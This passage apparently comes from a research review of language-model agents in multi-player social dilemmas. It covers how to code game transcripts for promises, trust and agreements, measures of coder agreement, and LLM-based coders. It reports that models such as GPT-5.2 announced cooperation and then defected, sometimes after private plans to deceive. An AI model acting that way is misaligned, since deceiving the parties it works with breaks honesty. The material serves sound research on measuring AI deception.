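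The payoffs allow a partial check because everyone shares the same bill, so in any round a player who orders the cheap dish gets exactly 5 points less than one who orders the expensive dish. If the majority always orders the expensive dish, Llama must have ordered the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds when it spoke first among GPT agents, and in about 52 per cent among Claude agents. Shi and colleagues mention gaps of "up to 5.00 points" in their conference abstract, which matches the difference within a round but none of their published averages.

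The GPT agents broke 79 per cent of their announcements in that condition, so they often promised to order the cheap dish and didn't. This fits Shi and colleagues' account. But the Claude agents broke only 14 per cent, and since they almost always ordered the expensive dish, they must usually have said they would. Llama still ordered the cheap dish about half the time with the Claude agents, more often than with the GPT agents, who kept promising to order it too. Misplaced trust can therefore explain little of Llama's larger loss to Claude. Llama may just tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it did among its own copies.

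A payoff gap also doesn't always mean that one model exploited another. Shi and colleagues write that the gaps in El Farol were below 0.40 points, but their full results include a gap of 8.51 for one Claude agent among four Llama agents. Llama almost always stayed at home in this game and got nothing, so Claude could go to a nearly empty bar and get 10 points without reducing the others' payoffs.

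The results for groups with two minority agents are harder to interpret because some of the labels may be wrong. In the Diner's Dilemma, the published gap reverses when two Llama agents play with three GPT agents, and Llama earns 2.85 points more than GPT. In El Farol, a single GPT agent among Llama agents broke 41 to 44 per cent of its announcements, while the Llama agents broke 98 per cent. With two GPT agents, the published rates are nearly swapped, at 93 per cent for GPT and 43 per cent for Llama.

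Claude and GPT earned 2 points each when they played together, because both always ordered the expensive dish. When a single Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models announced the cheap dish at first, but by the fourth round they announced their real choices. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0. They had learned to rely on each other's announcements, but they cooperated no more than before.

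### What a private plan can show about intent

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's private plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model chooses its move. They therefore describe the rate as self-reported premeditation and warn against using it to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

The prompts are another reason for caution, because the program shows the agent its plan before it announces and again before it chooses its move. If the plan is "announce cheap, order expensive", the model may carry it out because those words are in its prompt. The plan would then help cause the deception, not just record an existing intention. The agent must also state separately what it plans to do and what it will say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. An agent without a planning step might break fewer announcements, but Shi and colleagues did not test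 this.

The classification can also miss plans that depend on what other agents announce. The prompt asks how the agent will react to the others' announcements, but the premeditation rate uses only the one move the agent says it intends to make. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent might plan to volunteer unless someone else offers. If it announces that it will volunteer, then reads another agent's offer and declines, the study would classify this as impulsive even though the agent followed its plan. Such cases could explain part of GPT-5.2's very low premeditation rate in that game.

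Private plans can be useful as predictions, whatever they reveal about intent. GPT's plans predicted almost every broken announcement in the Diner's Dilemma, but they were poor predictors in the Volunteer's Dilemma. GPT's plan differed from its announcement in 19.7 per cent of decisions there, made up of 18.4 per cent in which it still did what it had announced and only 1.3 per cent in which it did not. Most of the announcements it broke came after a plan that matched them.

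Experimenters could test whether a model's written plan affects its move by deleting the plan before the final choice or replacing it with one from another game. If the moves changed, the plan would have affected them. If they stayed the same, the plan might still reflect an intention formed some other way, or the plan and the move might both be habitual responses to the game.

### The closest games to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt

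The Diner's Dilemma is a Prisoner's Dilemma for five players. In both studies, each dish has a price and a value in points, and the expensive dish earns a player 3.8 points more than the cheap one, whatever the others order. But everyone gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude suggest that a model may promise to cooperate at the start of a Prisoner's Dilemma and then defect. Claude's later rounds suggest that its announcements may become honest without any rise in cooperation.

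Weakest Link resembles a Stag Hunt with six levels of effort, from 0 to 5. Each player receives three times the group's lowest effort minus twice their own. If everyone chooses 5, each gets 5 points. If one player chooses 0, anyone who chose 5 loses 10. A player who expects everyone to choose either 5 or 0 should choose 5 only if they are at least two thirds sure that all four others will. If the others choose independently, each must be about 90 per cent likely to choose 5. A player who chooses 0 scores 0 regardless of what the others do, so they have no reason to lie.

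Claude kept every announcement in this game and earned the maximum of 5 points in every round. GPT-5.2 was also mostly honest, but averaged only 0.62 points. In the fourth round, its agents broke 1 per cent of their announcements and earned an average of 0.64 points. To reach the best outcome in a game of this kind, players therefore need to announce high effort and believe each other, as well as keep their word.

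Neither study by Shi and colleagues includes games without announcements, so we can't tell from them whether talking changed what the models did. Group size also matters, because a player who retaliates in the Diner's Dilemma by ordering the expensive dish punishes those who cooperated as well as the defector. This may make an agreement harder to sustain than in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where retaliation affects only the defector.

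GPT-5.2 almost never did what it announced in Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, but it usually kept its offers to cooperate in Anwar and Georgalos's two-player games with people. The experiments differ in the number of players, the kind of partner, the instructions and the form of the messages, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results. Shi and colleagues could compare the stated option directly with the chosen one, while Anwar and Georgalos let players write freely and first had to decide which messages counted as promises.

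## How transcripts are coded for trust, deception and agreements

When players write freely, researchers have to code the messages before they can compare words with moves. Coding means reading the text and recording whether it contains, say, a promise. Researchers decide how much text to judge at a time, write a rule for each category, and code the text without looking at the moves, then match the codes to the moves.

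### How much text to judge at a time

A single message is the simplest unit to code, but its meaning often depends on other messages. "OK" accepts a proposal if the partner has just made one, and otherwise means very little. A round is a better unit for agreements, because one player's proposal and the other's acceptance are in separate messages. Only a whole supergame can show whether two players kept an agreement to cooperate until the end.

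Anwar and Georgalos treated everything one speaker wrote in one chat as one coding unit. Their coders judged one speaker at a time and read the partner's text only to interpret what that speaker meant. An online coding tool from NYU Abu Dhabi lets users define a unit as either all the messages in a channel or only those from one sender.

The choice of coding unit affects the measured rate of promises. When people chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, 63 per cent of single-speaker units contained a promise, but in 99 per cent of chats at least one of the two speakers made one. Promise rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same unit.

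### Rules for each category

A good coding rule specifies what to include and gives an example of something similar to leave out. The codebook below is for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which A means cooperate and B means defect. Its rules for proposals, acceptances and conditional promises follow those of Anwar and Georgalos.

| Category | Code it when the speaker | Near miss to leave out |
|---|---|---|
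| Proposal | Suggests what both players should do | "If we both pick A, we each get 3" |
| Acceptance | Agrees to a plan the partner has stated | "OK", when there is no plan to accept |
| Promise | Says it will cooperate | "A would be nice" |
| Conditional promise | Says it will cooperate if the partner does | "If you choose B, so will I" (a threat) |
| Threat | Says it will defect if the partner does | "I'm choosing B this round" (no condition) |
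| Reproach | Blames the partner for a past move | "We both got 1 point last time" |
| Apology | Expresses regret for its own past move | "That was unlucky" |
| Appeal to trust | Asks the partner to believe it | "I trust you" |
| Payoff reasoning | Uses the points to argue for a move | "I have 9 points so far" |

One message can belong to several categories. Coders should record any announced move separately, because a player can announce that it will defect. *CAT* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) provides coding software and a template for a coding manual, which researchers can use as a starting point.

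Coders should not see the moves, because someone who knows that a player defected may read an ambiguous message as a lie. Later messages may still reveal the moves, since players often mention earlier rounds. Coders can reduce this problem by reading the rounds in order and finalizing the codes for each one before reading the next.

The researcher then matches each message to the sender's next move. The raw answers are worth checking at this point, because a parser that records an empty answer as a defection would also code a promise to cooperate as broken when the model had not chosen to defect.

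### Three kinds of evidence for trust

A player can express trust in words, give its partner a trust rating, or choose a move that will lose it points if the partner does not cooperate. These three signs of trust may not match, so researchers should report them separately.

A player's messages are the weakest evidence of trust, because a player who writes "I trust you" may only want to seem friendly. Ratings of trust are more direct, but each question should measure only one thing. Shi and colleagues' trust score combined honesty with cooperation. Researchers could separate the two by asking how likely the partner is to do what it announced and, in a second question, how likely it is to cooperate.

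A player's willingness to risk a loss is easier to interpret in the Stag Hunt, where a player that trusts its partner has good reason to take the risk. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, even a player that fully trusts its partner earns more by defecting, so cooperation may reflect generosity or habit as well as trust.

### When a broken announcement is deception

Researchers can call a broken announcement deception only if they have evidence of earlier intent, such as the private plans that Shi and colleagues use to calculate their premeditation rate. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) also compares private with public text, but in a prediction market rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma or Stag Hunt. Each AI trader receives private information, posts public comments and writes notes that only its future self can read. Galanis measures how similar the notes and comments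 are and how much shorter the comments are, and has another model judge how much the comments reveal about the trader's private information.

The first two measures alone cannot identify a lie. In 99 per cent of the markets, the public messages were on average shorter than the private notes and differed from them in content. But a trader may write a short comment because it has little to add or is withholding information. Withholding information can mislead others without contradicting anything the trader has written.

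Research on the board game Diplomacy shows another way to label deception. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so a player can promise support and attack instead. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae and colleagues identified alliances and betrayals from the moves, then looked for signs of betrayal in the earlier conversation. These labels do not depend on how a coder reads the messages, but they cannot show when the betrayer decided to attack.

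In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues had the player sending each message mark whether it was meant to be truthful, and the player receiving it mark whether it seemed truthful. Together, the two labels distinguish lies the receiver believed from lies the receiver noticed, and identify honest messages the receiver doubted. Experimenters could ask language models for the same labels before each move, but asking a model whether it is lying might change what it does next, just as asking for a private plan might.

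### What counts as an agreement

An agreement requires one player to make a proposal and the other to accept it. If both players write "I will choose A", they have made matching promises but not an agreement, because neither has accepted a proposal.

Coders should then record what each player is to do, for how long, and what happens if someone does not do it. "Let's both choose A" leaves the duration open, so a defection five rounds later may or may not break the agreement. A sanction can also apply to only one player.

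### An invented transcript, coded

Two invented agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Agent 1 writes first in each round, and Agent 2 reads its message before replying.

In round 1, Agent 1 writes, "Let's both choose A in every round. I'll start with A." Agent 2 replies, "Agreed. But if you choose B, I'll choose B in the next round." In round 2, Agent 1 writes, "Same again," and Agent 2 replies, "I'll be fair to you."

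In round 3, Agent 1 writes, "You chose B after we agreed on A, so I'm choosing B now." Agent 2 answers, "Sorry. I'll choose A from now on." In round 4, Agent 1 offers to go back to A if Agent 2 chooses A too. Agent 2 replies, "I will. You can trust me, and we both earn more that way."

The coder fills in the third and fourth columns first, and the researcher adds the moves afterwards:

| Round | Agent | Codes | Announced move | Actual move |
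|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Proposal, promise | A | A |
| 1 | 2 | Acceptance, threat | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | Proposal | A | A |
| 2 | 2 | Promise, or none | A, or none | B |
| 3 | 1 | Reproach | B | B |
| 3 | 2 | Apology, promise | A | A |
| 4 | 1 | Conditional promise | A, if Agent 2 does too | A |
| 4 | 2 | Acceptance, promise, appeal to trust, payoff reasoning | A | B |

In round 1, the agents clearly agree that both will choose A in every round and that Agent 2 will defect in the next round if Agent 1 defects. The agreement does not cover what Agent 1 may do if Agent 2 defects. A coder can understand Agent 1's two-word message in round 2 only after reading round 1.

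Coders could reasonably disagree about whether Agent 2's message in round 2, "I'll be fair to you", is a promise to choose A or just a friendly remark. If it is not a promise, Agent 2 broke the agreement from round 1 but made no false announcement in round 2.

Coders could also disagree about Agent 1's defection in round 3. The defection matches what Agent 1 announced in that round but conflicts with the agent's proposal to choose A in every round. One coder might call it a broken agreement and another a justified response to Agent 2's defection. A codebook can settle this with a rule, for example that a player may defect once in response to a defection without breaking the agreement.

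Agent 2's defection in round 4 contradicts a clear promise, but a coder cannot tell from the messages and moves alone whether Agent 2 already meant to defect when it made the promise or changed its mind later. Agent 2 might also have been carrying out its threat from round 1, since Agent 1 had just chosen B. But Agent 2 had promised afterwards to choose A, so the defection would count as a broken promise under a rule that later statements replace earlier ones.

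Suppose the program had also saved Agent 2's private plans, which were "choose B" in round 2 and "go back to A" in round 4. Agent 2 then appears to have changed its mind in round 4, so that defection does not count as deception. In round 2 it planned to defect, but its message was a vague sentence containing the word "fair". The transcript has one deceptive round if the coder reads that sentence as saying Agent 2 would cooperate, and none otherwise.

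### How far two coders agree

Because of such cases, at least two people should code the same sample independently. The share of cases in which they agree can be misleading, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here P₀ is the share of cases in which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share in which they would agree if their choices were unrelated. Suppose two coders each mark 50 of 100 messages as promises, and they code 80 of the messages the same way. By chance, both would mark a message 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time, and both would leave it unmarked another 25 per cent of the time. Pₑ is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Researchers usually describe a kappa of 0.6 or more as substantial agreement and 0.8 or more as near perfect.

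If each coder instead marks 90 of the 100 messages as promises, they will agree about 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.81 + 0.01), so the same 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11.

Kappa can also be very low when coders almost always agree. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, the two human coders agreed in 98.5 per cent of 198 cases about whether a speaker had predicted what the partner would do, but kappa was −0.007. Both figures would result if one coder marked one case as a prediction and the other marked two different cases. The coders agreed that such predictions were rare, but there is no sign that they could recognise one.

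*Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?* (Baranski, Cooper and Lee, 2026) also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive than kappa to rare categories. Researchers should report how often each category occurs, and calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements.

### How much a promise reveals

Researchers often report the share of promises that players kept. That share can be high even if promises barely help predict what players do. Suppose a model promises to cooperate in 99 of 100 messages and cooperates after 90 of the 100. It keeps at most 90 of its 99 promises, or 90.9 per cent. Someone who ignored the messages but knew the model's overall cooperation rate would already expect it to cooperate 90 per cent of the time.

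More generally, if C means that the writer cooperates,

P(C | promise) ≤ P(C)/P(promise).

When people chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, 99.2 per cent of the model's 849 units contained a promise. If a reader already expected it to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, seeing a promise could raise that estimate to at most 90.7 per cent. The absence of a promise might be a strong sign that the model would defect, but only about seven units lacked one.

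A better measure of what promises reveal is the difference between cooperation after promises and cooperation after other messages. Anwar and Georgalos publish what is needed to calculate it:

| Chat | Units with a promise | Cooperation after a promise | Cooperation after other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and GPT-5.2, once per supergame | 68% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| Person and GPT-5.2, every round | 63% | 88.5% | 81.0% |
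| Two people, every round | 45% | 84.6% | 78.1% |

The 7.5-percentage-point difference in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but it may have little to do with promises. GPT-5.2 wrote about 842 of the 1,072 units that contained a promise, while people wrote about 619 of the 626 that did not. The comparison is therefore largely between GPT-5.2 and people, and it would show a difference if GPT-5.2 simply cooperated more often. A fair test would compare promises with other messages from the same speaker.

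Even then, the difference would not show that making a promise causes a player to keep it. A player who already intends to cooperate may be more willing to promise, and a player who has just suffered a defection may write about something else.

A message's category can be misleading. With chat every round, for example, speakers cooperated after only 58 per cent of messages about forgiving a defection or repairing cooperation, compared with 89 per cent of other messages. Anwar and Georgalos explain that these speakers typically announced one round of defection and offered to return to cooperation afterwards. Because these defections matched what the speakers had said, coders should record the announced move as well as the category.

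### Turning the codebook into a program

Anwar and Georgalos had 3,604 units to code, so they wrote a program to apply their codebook. The codebook has twelve yes-or-no categories, including proposals, promises, threats and payoff reasoning. Each unit also gets exactly one of nine labels for the strategy the speaker states. Six labels are for the strategies estimated from the players' moves, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The other three are for a conditional rule too vague to identify, any other rule, and no rule.

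Under the coding definitions, "Let's both choose A" does not count as a strategy of always cooperating, because it doesn't specify what the speaker will do if the partner defects. A plan for the current round alone doesn't count as a strategy either.

The program is 357 lines long and searches for about 1,150 wordings. It splits the text into messages and clauses, checks each category, removes questions, and then assigns a strategy. Removing questions prevents "will you always choose A?" from counting as a rule. If a speaker threatens to switch to B in the next round "and stay there", the program labels the strategy grim trigger rather than tit-for-tat, because permanent punishment takes priority.

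A program that codes transcripts by matching set wordings gives the same answer every time and returns the words that led to each code. It never receives the moves, so they cannot influence the coding. But it can detect only the wordings it contains, and a researcher would have to revise many of them for a different game.

To check it, Anwar and Georgalos drew 200 chats, 150 of them representative and 50 chosen because they were difficult or especially informative. The two of them coded all 386 units independently and then settled their disagreements. They used half the chats to develop the program's rules and kept the other half for a single test:

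| Code | Program and settled human codes: agreement (kappa) | The two people, before discussion: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 87.4% (0.76) | 77.3% (0.60) |
| Proposal | 85.9% (0.70) | 69.7% (0.38) |
| Promise | 90.9% (0.81) | 84.3% (0.66) |
| Conditional cooperation | 92.4% (0.81) | 94.4% (0.87) |
| Threat | 98.0% (0.95) | 94.4% (0.86) |

The program did at least as well as the human benchmark on ten of thirteen codes. But the comparison favours the program, because settled codes contain fewer mistakes than those of a single coder. Suppose two people and a program are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The two people would agree with each other in 82 per cent of cases, while the program would agree with perfectly settled codes in 90 per cent, even though it is no more accurate than they are.

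Anwar and Georgalos also used the 386 units they had coded by hand to test whether their conclusions depended on whether a person or the program did the coding. Most results barely changed. The result for threats changed more because there were few of them: 14 of 23 threats (61 per cent) came before a defection with the human codes, and 9 of 19 (47 per cent) with the program's codes. Both estimates are imprecise, but either could support the claim that players often do not carry out their threats.

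The program also missed 6 of the 18 grim-trigger statements in the test, labelling them as unidentified conditional rules. The published share of speakers who threatened permanent punishment is therefore probably too low. Both coders knew what the study was about because they had designed it. Coders without a stake in the results would provide a stronger check.

### Paying people to agree

Under standard coding, coders earn the same whether or not they are careful. In *Classification of natural language messages using a coordination game*, Houser and Xiao (2010) instead reward coders for choosing the same category as other coders. Because the coders cannot talk to each other, each does best by choosing the category that most people would see in the message. Houser and Xiao argue that this method has advantages over standard coding and over asking players to classify their own messages, possibly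 because the rewards matter to the coders.

This method works well for promises, because what matters to a listener is usually how people would understand the words. It works less well for deception, because coders can agree that a message sounds honest when its writer is lying, and the payment gives them no reason to look for a less obvious meaning. If nearly all messages are promises, coders could also earn the reward by choosing "promise" every time without reading the messages, so researchers still need to check kappa.

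### Language models as coders

Before language models became good enough to code transcripts, researchers trained simpler programs on transcripts that people had already coded. Penczynski tested such tools in 2019. A language model can work directly from a codebook without this training.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, gave four models codebooks written for human coders. One of them asks whether a message from a public goods game contains a promise or only empty talk, and the companion site to the study has the full text. The table shows how often each model matched the human codes for promises:

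| Instructions | GPT 5.4 | Qwen 3.5 397B | GPT 5.4-nano | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line definition | 73% | 71% | 61% | 64% |
| Full codebook, no examples | 74% | 66% | 64% | 63% |
| Full codebook and 21 examples | 88% | 87% | 72% | 79% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Adding the full definitions alone hardly helped, probably because the models could already recognise a typical promise. The examples may have shown how these particular coders classified borderline messages. Çelebi and Penczynski summarise the accuracy across their three coding tasks as 82 to 88 per cent, but that range is for GPT 5.4. The other models scored between 68 and 87 per cent.

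Even 88 per cent is probably too high for a complete set of transcripts, because Çelebi and Penczynski tested the models only on the 1,494 statements on which both human coders agreed. The coders often disagreed about promises, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48 (like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement), so the test left out the doubtful cases, such as "I'll be fair to you".

Baranski and colleagues compared how language models and people coded all the messages from three published experiments. One was the trust game Charness and Dufwenberg had used to study promises. Three models coded every message five times, and the most common answer became the final code. The models found promises in about 51 of 91 cases, three newly hired assistants in 55, and the original coders in 48. Agreement (kappa) was 0.87 between the models and the assistants, and 0.80 between the assistants and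 the original coders. Trust and cooperation were significantly more common after a promise with every set of codes.

Across all sixteen categories, average kappa was 0.75 between the models and the assistants and 0.68 between the assistants and the original codes. The models cost $185 and took about seven and a half hours, compared with more than $1,000 and five weeks for the assistants.

Baranski and colleagues nevertheless advise against judging a model's coding only by how well it agrees with human coders. Suppose a human assistant codes 90 per cent of messages correctly, and a model matches the assistant 82 per cent of the time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, the model is correct in only 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 75.6 per cent of cases. In simulations with these numbers, the model often agreed with the assistant as well as a second assistant did. But in 36 per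 cent of those runs, the model's codes and the assistant's led to different conclusions about whether messages predicted behaviour. Baranski and colleagues therefore also repeat the original statistical tests with the new codes, and Anwar and Georgalos adopted this check.

### Where model judges go wrong

The models in that study had trouble with players' shorthand. In a three-person bargaining game, "50-50 me you?" proposes that two players split everything and leave the third with nothing. The assistants found talk of such deals in 40 per cent of the conversations, but the models found it in only 21 per cent. After Baranski and colleagues explained common abbreviations in the prompt, the models found it in 43 per cent and kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.76. In another game, the models often failed to interpret messages such as "same as before" because the prompt left out the earlier rounds. Agents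 that play many rounds together may well develop similar shorthand, so people should code a sample before a model codes the rest.

A majority vote among several models does not correct mistakes that most of them share. If three coders are each wrong 12 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 4 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but still 12 per cent when their errors are identical. Baranski and colleagues found that adding models improved agreement with people only modestly, and suspect that the models share biases. Çelebi and Penczynski found that successive generations of GPT models agreed with each other about promises (alpha of about 0.9) much more than the two human coders did. High agreement between models may therefore show only that they interpret messages in the same way.

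The wording and layout of a prompt can also change the codes, especially with small models and short instructions. Çelebi and Penczynski tried twelve format changes across the three tasks. When the prompts used one-line definitions, four changes significantly improved the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B and two reduced it. With the full codebook, none had a significant effect on that model. Changing the format is therefore an easy way to test whether the instructions are detailed enough. It also helps to repeat the coding with an identical prompt, because some answers change from one run to the next.

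A judge model that receives the complete log of a game sees the defection along with the promise, and may decide that the promise was insincere. Withholding the moves prevents this, but the problem is easy to overlook. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how much awareness models expressed of breaking their announcements, and gave it only cases in which the models had broken them. To measure the influence of the outcome, a researcher could have a judge code the same messages without the moves, with the real moves and with the moves reversed. If the codes for promises or apologies change, the judge is using the moves to interpret the words.

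Both main tests of model coders used messages written by people, so their results may not apply to transcripts of two models talking. Anwar and Georgalos offer some evidence on mixed transcripts. They had Claude Opus 5 code 286 units from the treatments with chat every round, many of which GPT-5.2 had written. Claude matched the settled strategy labels in 85 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.64, about the same as the agreement between the two human coders. Models state their rules more explicitly than people do, so their rules should be easier to code. But a coder built on the same model as a player may share that player's habits, and would then be least likely to notice what is odd about its messages.

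## From spoken agreements to binding ones

Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt have little to negotiate. One proposes that both cooperate, the other accepts, and the only open question is whether they do. Games with more to divide give better evidence of how models reach, keep or lose track of an agreement, although their incentives differ from those of these two games.

### Dividing a shared supply

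*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, May 2026) describes a game in which two agents buy from a common supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points. The agents write up to five messages each, then submit their purchases simultaneously. If their combined orders for any resource exceed the supply, neither gets any points for that round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds, with copies of themselves and with each other.

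Yao and colleagues measure conflict by dividing the most that two agents can earn together by the sum of what each could earn alone. In one of the most competitive scenarios, either agent could earn 27 points by using nine units of stone, but only ten are available. The best joint result is 29 points, with 27 for the agent that gets the stone and 2 for the other, so the ratio is 29/54, or 0.54. This scenario is closer to Snowdrift than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the hard part is deciding who gives way. Once the agents have agreed who gets the stone, the other gains nothing by ordering it too.

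Joint efficiency is the pair's total reward as a share of the best possible total. Talk raised it at every level of conflict:

| Ratio (lower means more conflict) | Joint efficiency, silent | Joint efficiency, with talk | Rounds within supply, silent | Rounds within supply, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

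The silent games used only pairs of the same model. The averages with talk match the published results for such pairs, so the comparison is fair, though there were fewer silent games.

Most of the gain came from agents no longer ordering the same things. At a ratio of 0.5, silent pairs that stayed within the supply reached about 83 per cent of the best total, compared with about 91 per cent for pairs that talked. But silent agents' orders were compatible in only about one round in five.

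Joint efficiency is a strict standard for agents told to maximise their own reward. In the stone example, the agents could also divide the stone so that one earns 18 points and the other 9. The total of 27 is less than 29, but an agent would sensibly prefer 9 points to 2. Taking turns with the stone would be better for both over several rounds, but the models rarely did this. In games where the projects stayed the same, the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3 per cent of the time, and pairs almost never alternated through all four rounds.

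### How partners lose an agreement

The agents ordered too much in 15.7 per cent of all rounds, often after agreeing on quantities in conversation. Yao and colleagues used a model as a judge, and it labelled 41.7 per cent of these failed rounds, and 17.1 per cent of rounds overall, as containing an abandoned agreement. Most abandoned agreements therefore did not cause the pair to exceed the supply. These figures are rough, because the judge's labels matched those of human coders only moderately (a kappa of about 0.4 or more for most labels, on a sample of 40 rounds).

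Yao and colleagues describe two ways agents abandon their own proposals in the transcripts. In proposer amnesia, an agent proposes a split, then works out a new purchase from scratch in its private reasoning without mentioning the split. In self-commitment abandonment, the partner accepts the proposal, but the agent then notices a purchase that would earn it more and chooses that instead. They suspect that both happen because the model fails to connect the agreed quantities with its final decision. This explains proposer amnesia well, but self-commitment abandonment looks more like ordinary temptation. Yao and colleagues leave separating such failures from rational defection to future work.

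Missing information is not the main reason for abandoned agreements. In another 120 games between Qwen and GPT-5 Mini, both agents could see each other's projects from the start. They over-ordered in 8.1 per cent of rounds instead of 12.3, and efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent. But the rate of abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

Keeping an agreement can also be a mistake. When a pair had made compatible but inefficient purchases, it made exactly the same purchases again 23.1 per cent of the time with private projects and 46.7 per cent when both agents could see everything. The agents seem to have settled on a plan early and stopped looking for a better one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, two players who are already cooperating cannot both do better.

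### When agents know whom to distrust

An agreement between several parties can fail even when most of them want it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026), Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues had five agents negotiate over projects such as a drone delivery service. Each deal settles five issues with four options each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Every agent has private scores for the options and a minimum total that it should accept. The agents take turns proposing a deal, and the others vote. A deal needs four of the five votes, counting the proposer's. It takes effect as soon as it passes, so unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no agent can accept a deal and then break it.

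One of the five agents has a secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The other four can pass a deal without it, and every game has at least seven deals that meet all four of their minimums. The same agents play 20 games, with new projects each time, so the four can learn which agent is obstructing them.

What they learn is stored in a trust vector, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each of the other agents. All the numbers start at 0.5. After each game, the agent reads the public transcript and updates them in one of three ways:

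- In the beta reputation system, the model counts good and bad observations, and a formula turns them into a score. With g good and b bad observations, after discounting older ones, trust is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2).
- With a rubric, the model scores five behaviors, such as how often an agent's vote was decisive in blocking a deal.
- In free-form assessment, the model chooses its own criteria.

The last two methods calculate the new trust value by adding 70 per cent of the old value to 30 per cent of the new assessment. For example, a trust value of 0.5 would drop to 0.38 after an assessment of 0.1. Transcripts of earlier games do not carry over, so these numbers are the only memory an agent has. In the trust-agnostic control, agents get the same prompts without the vector or any mention of trust.

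The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both set to reason before answering. In the setting with two hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum, agents ranked the saboteur below all the others in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. But this knowledge alone did not significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal. The table gives that share, with ranges covering the three methods of updating trust:

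| Games ending in a deal | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | All scores 0.5, with instructions | Random scores, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 31.0% | 33.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 36.5% | 46.5% |
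| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% | 49.0% | 55.5% |

Grok reached more deals when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. The largest gain was 23 percentage points. In that setting, random scores with the same instructions gave a gain of 10 points. This smaller gain was not statistically significant, but the instructions may still account for part of the increase. Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well with two of the three methods, but its agreement rate rose significantly in only one of the two settings.

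Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the deals that agents miss by using their trust badly. To estimate it, they took the scores that Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had the instructions. With one hard bargainer and the same scores, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points. The largest gain started from an agreement rate of 35.5 per cent, 10 points below the control, so part of it only made up for what looks like a harmful effect of showing scores without explanation.

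Many failed games were near misses, in which one hard bargainer and the saboteur rejected a deal that would have met every honest agent's minimum. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it inferred in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that its own vote would decide the outcome, since the saboteur would certainly vote no. It had to see that distrusting one agent was a reason to accept another's offer, which is less obvious than choosing to hunt stag with a trusted partner in a Stag Hunt. The prompts also told hard bargainers to hold out, so some of the missed deals followed from their instructions.

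### Alliances in a game with one winner

In *Cooperate to Compete* (April 2026), O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues study agreements that everyone knows are temporary. Four players fight over a map of twelve territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two regions. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with an opponent. They might agree to share information or not to attack each other, but nothing enforces the agreement. Only one player can win, so unlike in a Stag Hunt, two allies can't both get their best outcome. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may gain by betraying a partner who keeps an agreement, but the gain depends on the state of the board.

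The six models tested won 22.2 per cent of games on average. When one player could not negotiate, its win rate fell to 12.3 per cent. This shows that a player does worse when excluded from the talks. It does not show what would happen in a silent game, because the other three players could still talk, or whether talk benefits the players as a group, because someone wins every game.

The models kept 70.2 per cent of their agreements, and people who played against them kept 65.4 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), although O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable. The difference is significant only when they compare people with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7 per cent.

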